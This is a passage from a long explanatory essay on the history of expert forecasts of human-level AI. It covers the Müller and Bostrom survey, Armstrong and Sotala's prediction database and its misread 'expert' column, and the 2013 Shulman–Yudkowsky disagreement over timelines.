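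Before asking for dates, the questionnaire defined a "high-level machine intelligence", again abbreviated to HLMI, as one that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level" because they expected it to put people off. They also wanted a new term because "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" might have associated the poll with a particular camp. They first asked about promising research approaches, partly to make respondents think about what HLMI would involve before estimating when it would arrive.

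For each of the three probabilities, respondents picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never". The combined medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. For the most-cited researchers they were 2024, 2050 and 2070. (AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) and the post *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* both list 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most-cited group, but those are the combined figures.)

The much-quoted date of 2040 depends heavily on how many people from each group replied. It was the median among the AGI participants, who made up 42% of the sample because of their high response rate. The medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050. If the Greek researchers had replied at the same rate as the AGI participants, there would have been about 160 of them instead of 26, and the combined date would probably have been close to 2050. Müller and Bostrom's own summary, "around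 2040-2050", describes the results better than the single year.

AI Impacts gives two reasons to think the ten-year gap reflects bias among AGI researchers. The people most optimistic about a project are the most likely to join it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers also worked on the problem most directly and may have known something that others didn't. The poll results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

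### A mean of 2081, and the people who said never

The *average* 50% date in Müller and Bostrom's poll was 2081, which is 41 years after the median. The reason is that the answers could not go earlier than 2012 but could go almost three thousand years later. Five invented answers show the effect:

$$\frac{2030 + 2035 + 2040 + 2050 + 2250}{5} = 2081.$$

The median of these five is 2040. Four of the five expect HLMI by 2050, but one person who expects it two centuries later pulls the mean past the other four dates. If that person changed the answer to 3000, the mean would rise to 2231. In the real sample of 170, a single answer of 3000 adds about six years to the mean. All four groups show the same pattern, with mean 50% dates between 2072 and 2097.

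Someone who gives a late answer, such as even odds of human-level AI by 2250, may have thought about it as carefully as anyone else. But the mean depends on whether that person writes 2250 or 3000, and probably nobody has grounds for choosing between those two.

Two people ticked "never" for the 10% date, seven for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. A person could tick "never" for the 90% date without thinking that HLMI is impossible. Someone who is 85% sure that it will happen eventually would have to tick that box, because in their view the probability will never reach 90%.

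If Müller and Bostrom left "never" out of the medians too, the omission hardly affects the 50% date. Seven of the 170 people gave that answer, and counting them as later than everyone else would move the median by only three or four places. For the 90% date, 28 people are missing, and counting them the same way would move the median about fourteen places towards the later dates. The figure of 2075 is therefore probably too early for the whole group, but how much too early depends on how closely the answers around it were bunched.

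The same omission may explain why the most-cited researchers' medians are 26 years apart between the 10% and 50% dates but only 20 years apart between the 50% and 90% dates. Forecasts of this kind usually have a long tail, so the second gap is larger. In the 2011 poll, for example, the gaps were 22 years and 100 years. If the researchers with the longest tails ticked "never" for 90%, the sample included their 50% dates but not the late ends of their forecasts.

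### The people who didn't answer

People who think the question is silly tend not to fill in questionnaires about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part and allowed Müller and Bostrom to quote his reply. He called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and wrote that any talk of imminent superintelligence "shows no understanding of the failure of all work in AI".

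To find out whether the majority who had not responded agreed with Dreyfus, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, eleven from the Thessaloniki group and seventeen from the most-cited group, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than that group's previous respondents had. The one from Thessaloniki expected it later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, but they acknowledged that the sample was far too small for confidence.

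They were right to try, but the result is close to worthless because 25 of the 28 still didn't answer, and those were presumably the people with the least patience for the subject. The AI@50 vote is better evidence on this point, despite its stricter question. Its voters pressed a button on a wireless device during a conference session, which took much less effort and goodwill than answering a stranger's email. Four in five of them said more than 50 years or never.

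### "Virtually all cognitive tasks" and "most human professions"

Both FHI polls used the abbreviation HLMI but defined it differently, so a machine could meet one definition and fail the other. The 2011 definition covered virtually everything people do with their minds, including original science, while the later one covered "most" professions. A machine that did the work of accountants, translators, drivers and shop assistants but did no original science might meet only the later definition. A program without a capable body might meet only the 2011 definition, depending on how one counted professions.

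Müller and Bostrom acknowledged this last difficulty, writing that in hindsight they might have explained whether they meant most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people have. The phrase "a typical human" is also ambiguous. A typical human would be a very bad surgeon, so under a literal reading a robot surgeon could meet the definition with very little skill. Most respondents probably took the phrase to mean a typical member of the profession. One expert wrote back that they couldn't say what a typical human was, but Müller and Bostrom persuaded this person to answer anyway.

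On the whole, the later definition looks easier to meet, since its wording is "most" rather than "virtually all", so one would expect earlier dates. The combined median was indeed ten years earlier than in 2011. But the three groups not drawn from an AGI conference gave 50% dates of 2048 to 2050, practically the same as the 2011 median. Either the new definition made little difference to them, or it did and they were otherwise more pessimistic than the 2011 audience. Many people may well have read the definition quickly and then given their usual date for "human-level AI", whatever they understood by that.

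The 90% dates changed far more, from 2150 to 2075. The definition may well have affected these dates, since a few abilities that are hard for machines could delay reaching "virtually all" by decades without delaying "most".

### What *Superintelligence* did with the numbers

According to the invitation letter, Bostrom would use the answers in a forthcoming book, and he presents them near the end of the first chapter of *Superintelligence*. He gives the medians for the four groups and the combined sample, followed by Nilsson's dates from the Kruel interviews, which Bostrom considered representative of the views of many experts in the area. He keeps the poll's definition of HLMI, which refers to most human professions, but expands the abbreviation as "human-level machine intelligence", a term avoided in the poll.

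Bostrom warned that the samples were small and not necessarily representative. He also thought the medians put too little probability on late dates. Assuming scientific work continued without major disruption, a 10% chance that HLMI would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, seemed too low to him, because AI researchers had more often underestimated than overestimated the difficulty of making systems work reliably in the real world.

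Bostrom was deliberately modest in saying that the polls hinted at a "weak conclusion", that human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later, and that the subject deserved a closer look. The polls can support that much, because even if selection made the medians twenty or thirty years too early, there would still be a substantial chance of human-level AI within the lifetime of people who were then at school. Müller and Bostrom were similarly careful in their paper, where they said they aimed to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions.

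Newspaper reports were not always as cautious. A Bloomberg article in the NZ Herald gave the combined results with several sensible caveats, but then said that the brightest minds in the field were predicting "the end of human intellectual supremacy by midcentury". The respondents had given even odds of HLMI, a machine that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. When Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, the most-cited researchers gave only a 50% chance of them within thirty years after HLMI.

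A different confusion came up in the LessWrong thread *Will superintelligent machines destroy humanity?*, about a review of the book. The review gave a figure for 10 percent of researchers, but 2022 was the year by which the median respondent saw a 10% chance of HLMI. One commenter checked the paper's graph to see whether the reviewer might still be right, and read from it that about one respondent in ten had given even odds of HLMI by 2020 or so. By that reading, the poll had early outliers, some with earlier dates than Legg's.

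The table gives the median dates from all four exercises.

| Poll | Replies | What the dates are for | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, March 2009 | 21, response rate unknown | Passing a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| | | Third-grade ability | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| | | Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| FHI conference, January 2011 | 35, about 41% | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
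| Kruel interviews, 2011–12 | 20 full answers from 37 people | Roughly human ability in science, mathematics, engineering and programming (later wording) | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, all groups | 170 of 549, 31% | Most human professions, as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88, 49% | Same | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
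| AGI conferences | 72 of 111, 65% | Same | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250, 10% | Same | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100, 29% | Same | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

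## The 2012 study of past predictions and its error

By 2012, people had been publishing dates for human-level AI for about sixty years, and some of those dates had passed. In a search done for the Singularity Institute, Wang and Potter had found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala used them to assess how much to trust such predictions. Their most striking result, that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, came from a misread spreadsheet column, and the mistake went uncorrected until 2016.

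### Getting a year out of a sentence

The collection was broad enough to include philosophical arguments such as "computers can't think because they don't have bodies" (Armstrong 2012, *AI timeline predictions*). Only 95 of the entries included a date of some sort for human-level AI, and very few of those gave the date by which it was 50% likely.

Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year. He used the midpoint of a range and the median answer from a survey. If a prediction was only for partial AI or only for superintelligent AI, he used its date unchanged, reasoning that the collection had about as many of one as of the other. He had to judge whether phrases like "during this century" meant a range or a deadline. In a prediction made in 2000, that phrase would give 2050 as a range or 2100 as a deadline.

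Armstrong put all the data online in *AI timeline prediction data* and encouraged readers to make their own estimates from a copy that omitted his. One entry was his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer believed and had counted as a non-expert's.

AI Impacts later reread the statements to find the earliest year by which each implied that AI was more likely than not. On AI Impacts' edited version of the data, Armstrong's method gives a median of 2030 and AI Impacts' method gives 2037. Both methods can give misleading dates. Armstrong's could assign dates fifty years apart to "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years". Under AI Impacts' method, a statement that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 counts as a prediction of 3000.

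### Always about twenty years away

Forecasters' dates for human-level AI often differed by fifty years, and seven dates were later than 2100. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), a sequel to the 2012 paper, gives the standard deviation of the other dates as 26 years.

The predictions clustered in one range, 16 to 25 years ahead. This range included 21 of the 62 predictions (34%) that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, and 13 of the other 33 (39%). A cynical explanation is that a date in this range makes the forecaster's work look relevant, but nobody can show that it was wrong until the forecaster has retired. Armstrong and Sotala called the pattern only weak evidence that experts prefer the range, which seems right. Even honest forecasts have to peak somewhere, and if the median is about thirty years ahead, as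 AI Impacts found, a peak near twenty is not very surprising.

The dates of 15 predictions had already passed without human-level AI. Their lead times looked much like those of the other predictions, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old errors. This comparison is limited because only predictions with early enough dates could have failed by 2012. Armstrong partly answered this problem by noting that nobody in the collection had given a date more than fifty years ahead before the 1990s, so no long-range forecasts from that time were still pending. He explained that such forecasts were missing because people in the early decades were very willing to call AI impossible, which can't be plotted as a date. Later doubters were more likely to say "in a century or two". Some of the early forecasters' apparent optimism therefore comes from the pessimists being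 missing from the data.

AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 had similar lead times, though most were made within twenty years of one another, so large differences were unlikely. The six predictions from before 1980, however, all had lead times shorter than the median, which would happen by chance with a probability of $(1/2)^6$, or 1.6%.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate a life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only twelve (22%) fell within five years of it. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because perhaps 15% would fall that close by chance if the dates were scattered over several decades around people's life expectancies. A cleaner test is whether older people predict AI sooner. If the law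 held, a 30-year-old would put AI about fifty years away and a 70-year-old perhaps fifteen. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between people's ages and the number of years until their predicted dates, which is practically zero.

### Feedback, grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they looked at any predicted dates. Psychologists including James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had studied when experts' judgement is reliable, and found that it depends heavily on the task. Experts do well at tasks that repeat and that they can break into parts, and especially at tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, while someone who says in 2012 that human-level AI will arrive in 2040 may have to wait 28 years. Of the ten task features they listed, Armstrong and Sotala found only one that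 clearly favoured AI forecasters, which was that everyone expects them to make some mistakes.

Forecasters can do better by splitting the question up, as The Uncertain Future's developers had done, or by making shorter-term predictions that can be checked. Kurzweil had made many such predictions in 1999 about the world of 2009. For the 2014 sequel, nine volunteers scored 172 of them, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Armstrong and colleagues thought this impressive because the predictions were often specific. But an assessment that Kurzweil had commissioned gave him 102 out of 108. Feedback doesn't help a forecaster who judges his own predictions that generously, and Armstrong and colleagues advised giving more weight to Kurzweil's model of exponential progress in computing than to his personal judgement.

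The other theoretical argument was about the kind of work AI would take. Armstrong and Sotala used "grind" to mean hard work and money, and "insight" to mean a new idea. People predict grind fairly well. Video games often come out late, but seldom absurdly late, and Moore's law has been steady because it averages the efforts of many engineers. It is much harder to predict when someone will have an insight.

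Many forecasters predicted AI for the year when they calculated that computers would match some property of the brain. This treats AI as a matter of work alone, which is justified only if the forecaster has shown that no new ideas are necessary. Armstrong and Sotala found that this argument was often missing, and they considered whole brain emulation one of the few cases where somebody had made it convincingly.

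Armstrong and Sotala's example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. They guessed that such an old problem probably wouldn't be solved soon, but said that any predicted date would need much wider error bars than a forecast of grind. AI seemed even harder to predict, because mathematicians at least knew they were missing a proof, whereas nobody knew which insights AI needed.

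The proof came on 20 November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found it while working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

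Forecasters had missed the date by decades. About a year earlier, 21 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had collectively predicted December 2059. In May 2026 the mathematician Alex Kontorovich told Howlett that "nothing is happening, and I don't really expect anything to happen" (*Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery*, 2026).

So Armstrong and Sotala were right about the error bars, and the miss also shows that insight can come much *earlier* than people expect. It makes their distinction harder to apply, though. Companies improve models like Claude partly by adding computing power and data, which is grind. If grind can produce a machine that helps to find new ideas, then the date of an insight depends partly on things that engineers know how to forecast. (The sequel had already called the distinction one of degree.)

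### The misread column

The public version of the database has no column for who was an expert. One column records how each person arrived at their prediction, with eight possible entries, including "causal model", "outside view" (forecasting from similar cases), "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions have the "expert authority" label, and Armstrong and Sotala had reported 62 experts and 33 non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace (2016) concluded that this label must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that there had been a mistake, and Sotala suggested the same explanation.

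"Expert authority" seems to have meant that a prediction relied on expert intuition without further argument. The label would cover an expert who simply named a year and a journalist who reported what experts thought, but not an expert who argued from a model. The study had therefore compared one mixture of experts and non-experts with another.

Kurzweil, Moravec and three others each appear both with and without the "expert" label. The AGI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were labeled non-experts, while Brad Darrach, who had written about a robot for *Life* magazine in 1970, was labeled an expert. Grace counted only about ten entries with obviously dubious labels, so the label did have some connection with expertise. She still thought readers could learn little about experts from the result.

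The 2014 sequel repeated the finding and supported it with standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, again taken from the wrong column. Even the correct column could not have shown whether experts were more accurate, since most of the predicted dates were still in the future. It could only have shown whether the two groups gave similar dates, which they might do simply because non-experts get their dates from experts.

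Grace found the problem because the data were public. She had no time to classify everyone properly, but AI Impacts had already sorted the people in its edited version of the data into four groups. Armstrong used these groups for a new analysis, which Grace published with the correction.

| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
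| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups look different in the new analysis. Armstrong described the AGI researchers as optimistic and similar to the futurists, and the "others" as pessimistic, but he also called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with counts of 7 out of 13 for the AGI researchers, 6 out of 22 for other AI researchers and 1 out of 8 for the "others". Chance alone would put the AGI researchers at least that far ahead of other AI researchers about one time in nine. The new analysis removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference, but there is too little data to show how much difference it makes.

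### Who publishes a date

AI Impacts also found that, among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for the "others", of whom there were only six.

One explanation, also raised about the polls, is that optimists are more likely to enter the field. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts used the gaps between groups' predicted dates to estimate how large this bias could be. It reasoned that several things, including wishful thinking, might make AGI researchers' dates too early, and few would make them too late. The selection effect is therefore probably no larger than the whole gap, roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else.

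AGI researchers were a small part of the AI field, but they made 13 of the 41 predictions since 2000, and about 40% of the surveys that AI Impacts knew of were aimed at them. Because they were overrepresented, a bias in their predictions would distort the overall picture. AI Impacts concluded that the combined predictions were probably too early by "roughly decades". This estimate assumes that the AGI researchers had no better information than anyone else.

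Even within one group, people who expect AI early have more reason to publish their dates. A book predicting AI in ten years is more exciting than one predicting it in a hundred, and its author is probably more worried. AI Impacts, in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, also found a mistake in how the original database recorded disagreements. Kurzweil had bet Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the database included Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's. The same omission can happen without any recording error. If ten people write books about the year 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it, and those who expect it later may have no reason to.

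To measure the effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, who gave predictions because they were asked. As a very rough estimate, the survey medians were less than a decade later, but individual comparisons varied a lot. Among Kruel's interviewees, the AI researchers' median was 11 years later than in comparable statements, while the AGI researchers' median was two years earlier.

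An older poll suggests that the difference was once larger. In 1973 Donald Michie asked people working in or around AI when machines would reach adult human level. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* (Sotala, 2013) reports that one person chose 10 years, 16 chose 20 years, 20 chose 50 years and 26 chose more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2023. But all six pre-1980 predictions in AI Impacts' collection were less than thirty years ahead, so the early enthusiasts whose dates failed were apparently not typical of their field.

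### What is left of the findings

The disagreement between forecasters doesn't depend on the faulty column. When dates differ by a century or so, many of them must be wrong by decades. AI Impacts drew that conclusion in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* in 2015, but thought the predictions taken together might still be fairly informative.

The tendency to predict human-level AI in about twenty years is weaker but still present in Armstrong's new analysis. In the original data, 36% of all predictions fell between 16 and 25 years ahead. In the new analysis, the same share is spread over a wider range, from 10 to 25 years ahead. AGI researchers and futurists made about two-thirds of the predictions in that range.

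The best remaining evidence that experts are unreliable is the psychological argument about feedback, along with some case studies in the sequel. In 1955 the organisers of the first AI conference, at Dartmouth College, proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. They knew computers as well as anyone alive and had broken the problem down sensibly. Armstrong and colleagues judged that the organisers' estimate would have seemed the most reliable one available at the time, but it was wildly wrong. Ten years later Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, correctly predicted that the optimism of the day would fade and that the ambiguity of language would cause serious trouble. He then went too far and wrote that nothing could be done "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent". The two cases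 show how hard it would have been to pick the better forecaster in advance, but Armstrong and colleagues chose them because they were famous, so they can't show how often outsiders beat experts.

One reader of Armstrong's 2012 post decided to ignore all such predictions as "pure noise". Another replied that people who distrust the experts usually end up trusting their own guess, and that they should instead widen their range of dates in both directions. Armstrong and Sotala likewise recommended "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any forecast. For someone with a median of 2040, that means giving more probability to both the 2020s and the next century.

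## What the researchers themselves believed, 2011 to 2013

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), a talk at that year's Singularity Summit, Armstrong begged the audience to increase their uncertainty about when AI would arrive. When someone asked whether this meant expecting AI later than most people did, he replied that the spread should go in both directions, since a crucial insight might come tomorrow. His own 80% range, which he had not fully formalised, was "something like 5 to 100 years".

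The range of 5 to 100 years runs from 2017 to 2112. If the remaining 20% is split evenly before and after the range, the median falls inside it but could be almost anywhere. The midpoint in years is about 2064. The proportional midpoint is about 2034, because 22 years is roughly four and a half times 5 years, and 100 years is roughly four and a half times 22. One of these dates is almost the same as Yudkowsky's, and the other is much of the way from there to Shulman's.

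Armstrong's argument for such a wide range started from Sandberg's simulations of brain emulation, which gave dates across the whole century. He argued that people had worked out the steps to emulation better than those of any other route, so forecasts with less reasoning behind them should be at least as uncertain. This is a fair point about what anyone could know, but human-level AI arrives with whichever route succeeds first, and the date of that first success can be less uncertain than the date for any one route.

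Another audience member suggested that economic factors mattered more than technological ones in cases like the space race. Armstrong had given them no weight because he was studying other people's predictions.

His colleagues' joint papers named no year. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, an abstract with one author from each institute, Salamon and Bostrom (2011) wrote only that broadly human-level AI "may be created" this century. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) went a little further in *Intelligence explosion*, arguing for "a substantial chance" of it before 2100. Their case for taking the subject seriously didn't need a more precise estimate, because they thought an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, and a danger of that size deserves study whether its chance of arriving this century is 40% or 90%. The date matters far more for deciding what to do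 first.

### A question under a post about cryonics

The disagreement between Shulman and Yudkowsky came out in January 2013, more or less by accident. ahartell (2013) reported on LessWrong, in *Update on Kim Suozzi (cancer patient in want of cryonics)*, that Suozzi, a young neuroscience student, had died of brain cancer. Alcor, a cryonics organisation, had preserved her at very low temperature in the hope that she could one day be revived. James Miller, who had interviewed Suozzi, commented that people who accepted Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity shouldn't expect her to wait too long.

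Shulman replied with several reasons to distrust Kurzweil's date, and another commenter asked for his own. Shulman's median estimate for "loosely human-level AI" was near the end of the century, assuming no catastrophe stopped progress. He was estimating when it would be technically feasible to build an AI able to do almost anything a person can do. He expected such an AI to be superhuman in many areas, as some programs already were.

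This was much later than the polls' medians, even though a date for technical feasibility ought to be relatively early.

When Yudkowsky took Shulman to mean 2100, Shulman answered that he had said only that his median was closer to 87 years away than to 32. Counting from 2013, those figures correspond to 2100 and 2045, so his median had to be later than about 2072. Yudkowsky then asked him in person for a number. Shulman averaged his last several predictions and got 2083.

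He had warned from the start that the estimate was not "very stable or solid", and the need to average recent answers supports this. He said he would revise it a lot if he saw the views of people who had both studied the question and built up strong records in forecasting exercises such as DAGGRE. Almost nobody fitted that description in 2013. Most of the people with published dates for AI had studied the subject but had no forecasting record that anyone could score.

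### Shulman's reasons

Computers had become cheaper throughout the roughly sixty years of AI research, so the field's progress had come from both better programs and better machines. Shulman expected the improvement in machines to slow dramatically during the century. Moore's law had always depended on making the parts of a chip smaller, and within ten to twenty years those parts would be about the size of atoms. Manufacturers would then need other improvements, such as more efficient materials, new designs or better cooling. Shulman thought the trend might plausibly falter at that point, though he wouldn't have been surprised if it continued for some time. The speed at which a chip carries out instructions one after another had already stagnated, as had the resolution of brain scans.

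He had also looked at measured progress on particular tasks, including games, speech, vision and navigation. Big innovations didn't seem to be coming much faster than they used to. If the trends continued, machines would need decades to match people even at many tasks that seemed to require far less than general intelligence. (He mentioned an informal measure of progress by the economist Robin Hanson as well, but noted that nobody had tried it on the fastest-moving fields.)

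The strength of this argument depends on how the tasks are connected. If researchers must solve speech, vision and navigation one at a time before they reach general intelligence, then thirty more years for vision means at least thirty more years for human-level AI. But if one new method can speed up progress on all of them, a forecaster who extends each old trend separately will get dates that are too late. Yudkowsky and Shulman came close to discussing this. Yudkowsky agreed with a comment on Hanson's measure that cited the recent success of machine learning. Shulman agreed that machine learning had been "on a roll", but wanted to know how much it had contributed to the performance figures for particular tasks.

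Shulman added that even technologies that work can take decades to compete with their rivals, citing solar panels and electric vehicles. This is a good reason to expect the *use* of AI to spread slowly, but it gives less support to his own date, which was for when human-level AI would become technically feasible.

Shulman also wrote that, among AI people, the view that AGI would come before the middle of the century was common mainly in groups selected for their enthusiasm about it, such as the participants in the AGI conference. Müller and Bostrom's poll, which ran at about that time, partly supports this. Such selection can explain why the AGI participants said 2040 while the other groups said about 2050, but Shulman's median of 2083 was more than thirty years later than the less enthusiastic groups' dates too. To justify that gap, one has to suppose that even the most-cited researchers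 who replied were unusually optimistic, or rely on the arguments about hardware and tasks.

Earlier forecasts had also failed. Shulman said that events had already falsified several of Moravec's predictions of AI progress, which were based on the growth of computing power. Progress had been decent, but slower than Kurzweil expected. In his early writings, Yudkowsky had put the Singularity at around 2008 to 2015 and said that the Singularity Institute would like to finish its work by 2008 or so. He later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

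Two shortcuts could have brought the date forward, but Shulman expected both to be slow. One was to make researchers more intelligent. Even if genetic methods were ready in ten to twenty years and heavily used ten years after that, the resulting children would need another twenty years to reach their most productive age, sometime between 2053 and 2063. Shulman thought most of the benefit would come in the last quarter of the century. The other shortcut was emulation, which needed very powerful computers and much better models of the brain. If AI was hard to build, he expected those models to be hard to build too, so emulation was unlikely to make up for slow progress in AI.

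Shulman summed this up by asking whether the field was halfway to human-level AI, assuming that progress could even continue at the same rate. If so, and if the second half takes as long as the first, human-level AI arrives around 2073, or later if the pace slows. If the first sixty years covered only a third of the distance, the same pace gives a date of about 2133. Shulman didn't do this calculation, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance, but it shows how someone could arrive at a date near 2080 without believing that progress would stop.

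### What Yudkowsky would have had to believe

Yudkowsky was at first astonished by Shulman's estimate. He called it "enormously optimistic" because he expected human-level AI to be a catastrophe unless someone first worked out how to make it safe. He said he would expect even emulations before 2100. He also called the disagreement "a rather important point" and asked how they could get more information about it.

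He then imagined learning that AGI had been developed only in 2120, without any great catastrophe in the meantime, and listed what else he would come to believe. The table gives the main items with Shulman's replies.

| If AGI came only in 2120, Yudkowsky would conclude that | Shulman's reply |
|---|---|
| Moore's law had almost completely stopped, or slowed for good, within 10 to 20 years of 2013 | Chips reach atomic scale at about that time, so the trend could well fail then |
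| Academic AI research had stagnated | What people call stagnation is mostly growth at a slower rate |
| The machine-learning methods used in stock trading had reached a plateau, stayed secret or never become general | None in that comment |
| Nanotechnology enthusiasts had been far too optimistic, nobody had cracked protein folding, or the field had stagnated | The enthusiasts had been too optimistic so far |
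| The world economy had slowed, and patent disputes and failing universities had held back innovation | Demographic decline made some slowdown plausible |
| Regulation had held back biotechnology forever | Even fast progress in biotechnology would help mostly late in the century |
| Sandberg had been wrong about nearly everything to do with emulation | Sandberg's own curve was wide, with its centre around 2075 |

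Yudkowsky found two of these easy enough to believe, the stagnation of academic AI and the regulation of biotechnology. He was surprised that he had to accept the others as well.

One reader asked why Yudkowsky had put all the items together, and whether a single failure on the list would lead to early AGI. But Yudkowsky had said that a late date would make him think each item more likely, not that each was necessary for a late date. It would therefore be a mistake to give each of the seven items a probability of, say, 30% and multiply them, which would make AGI in 2120 look almost impossible. Several items could also have the same cause. A long economic slowdown, for instance, might reduce investment in chips, university research and nanotechnology at once.

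The year 2120 was also a harder case than the one Shulman had argued for. It was 37 years later than his median, but his forecast was so broad that 2120 was still well within the range he had to take seriously.

His replies make most of the list look less strange, but they vary in quality. The one about Moore's law is strong because it gives a physical limit and a rough date for when chip makers would reach it. Neither of them had much evidence about nanotechnology. Yudkowsky was relying on news about protein folding and wondered whether the press releases exaggerated. A commenter cited one about a protein problem that a D-Wave quantum computer had solved, and Shulman pointed out that ordinary computers could already solve it. Machine learning was probably the most important item, but he did not answer it directly. Neither man's list mentions that somebody might spend vastly more money on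 computing power.

In their exchange about emulation, Yudkowsky and Shulman oddly both used Sandberg's model to support their own views. Yudkowsky took it to mean that emulation alone would probably bring human-level AI before 2100, while Shulman took its wide curve centred on 2075 as evidence that emulation would come late. Other routes can only make human-level AI arrive earlier, so Shulman's date of 2083 requires a later curve than Sandberg's. Shulman did say that the model's assumptions were debatable, that Sandberg himself was unsure about the neuroscience, and that other people's views should count too.

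### Why an early date seemed natural to Yudkowsky

The list shows what Yudkowsky found hard to believe, but not how he arrived at 2035. Some of his thinking appears in his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a long paper about how quickly an AI could improve itself. He argued there that an intelligence explosion could begin before any machine surpassed people at everything, because an AI might be very good at computer science while still bad at manipulating people. He guessed that the starting point lay somewhere between an improved version of the ordinary software that makes programs run faster and an AI with the talent of the mathematician John von Neumann, but faster and able to explore more ideas in parallel.

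Yudkowsky pointed to evolution in support of a fairly low threshold. Natural selection produced human intelligence through random mutation, without foresight or any understanding of what it was building, so he argued that the algorithm needed to design a human-level mind can't, in principle, be very sophisticated. He admitted that natural selection used an enormous amount of trial and error, and that programs with a similar method were nowhere near designing even a spider. But he saw a lot of room between blind evolution and a human computer scientist, and thought an AI somewhere in between might be enough.

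Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, in which an AI that could improve its own design would quickly gain the remaining abilities. Someone who believes this will expect human-level AI sooner than someone who thinks people must build every ability themselves. Yudkowsky's and Shulman's medians were not quite for the same event, but the different definitions don't explain the gap. If Yudkowsky was right, Shulman's kind of AI would arrive soon after the explosion.

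Yudkowsky also considered how often researchers got a chance to set off such an explosion. Every so often they build a program that is more intelligent than any earlier one that searched as many possibilities, or that searches more possibilities than any earlier one of equal intelligence. None of these advances had started an explosion. He applied Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never yet happened. After $n$ failures, the rule gives the next attempt a chance of $1/(n+2)$. The chance of at least one success in the next $m$ attempts is

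$$\frac{m}{n + m + 1}.$$

The next advance is thus unlikely to be the one that brings human-level AI, but the chance reaches 50% when $m = n + 1$, or after about as many advances as there have been already. Yudkowsky gave no years for this, and the rule is crude for someone who knows something about AI, but it can be turned into dates by assuming a rate of progress. If advances had come at a steady rate for sixty years and continued at that rate, the chance would reach 50% around 2074, close to the date implied by being halfway there. It would reach 50% in the early 2040s if they came twice as fast in future, and around 2135 if they came half as fast. Nearly all of the disagreement between Shulman and Yudkowsky is about this future rate. Shulman expected the decades after 2013 to bring roughly as much progress as earlier ones, or less, while Yudkowsky apparently expected them to bring more.

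### "I don't know which decade"

Yudkowsky did not think he or anyone else could work out the date. He wrote in the paper that everyone at MIRI would love to know it but did not see how to get strong information about it. His example was *Mind Children*, the 1988 book in which Moravec calculated that a computer would match the brain at a hundred trillion operations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, several years earlier than Moravec had predicted, but no human-level AI appeared. Yudkowsky thought people could forecast Moore's law far better than the amount of hardware AI would need, and that "a predictable number times an unpredictable number is an unpredictable number".

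He summed up his position as "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" He expected the builders of a formal model to learn from it only that a date which depends on many uncertain things is very uncertain. That is roughly what many visitors to The Uncertain Future learned from it.

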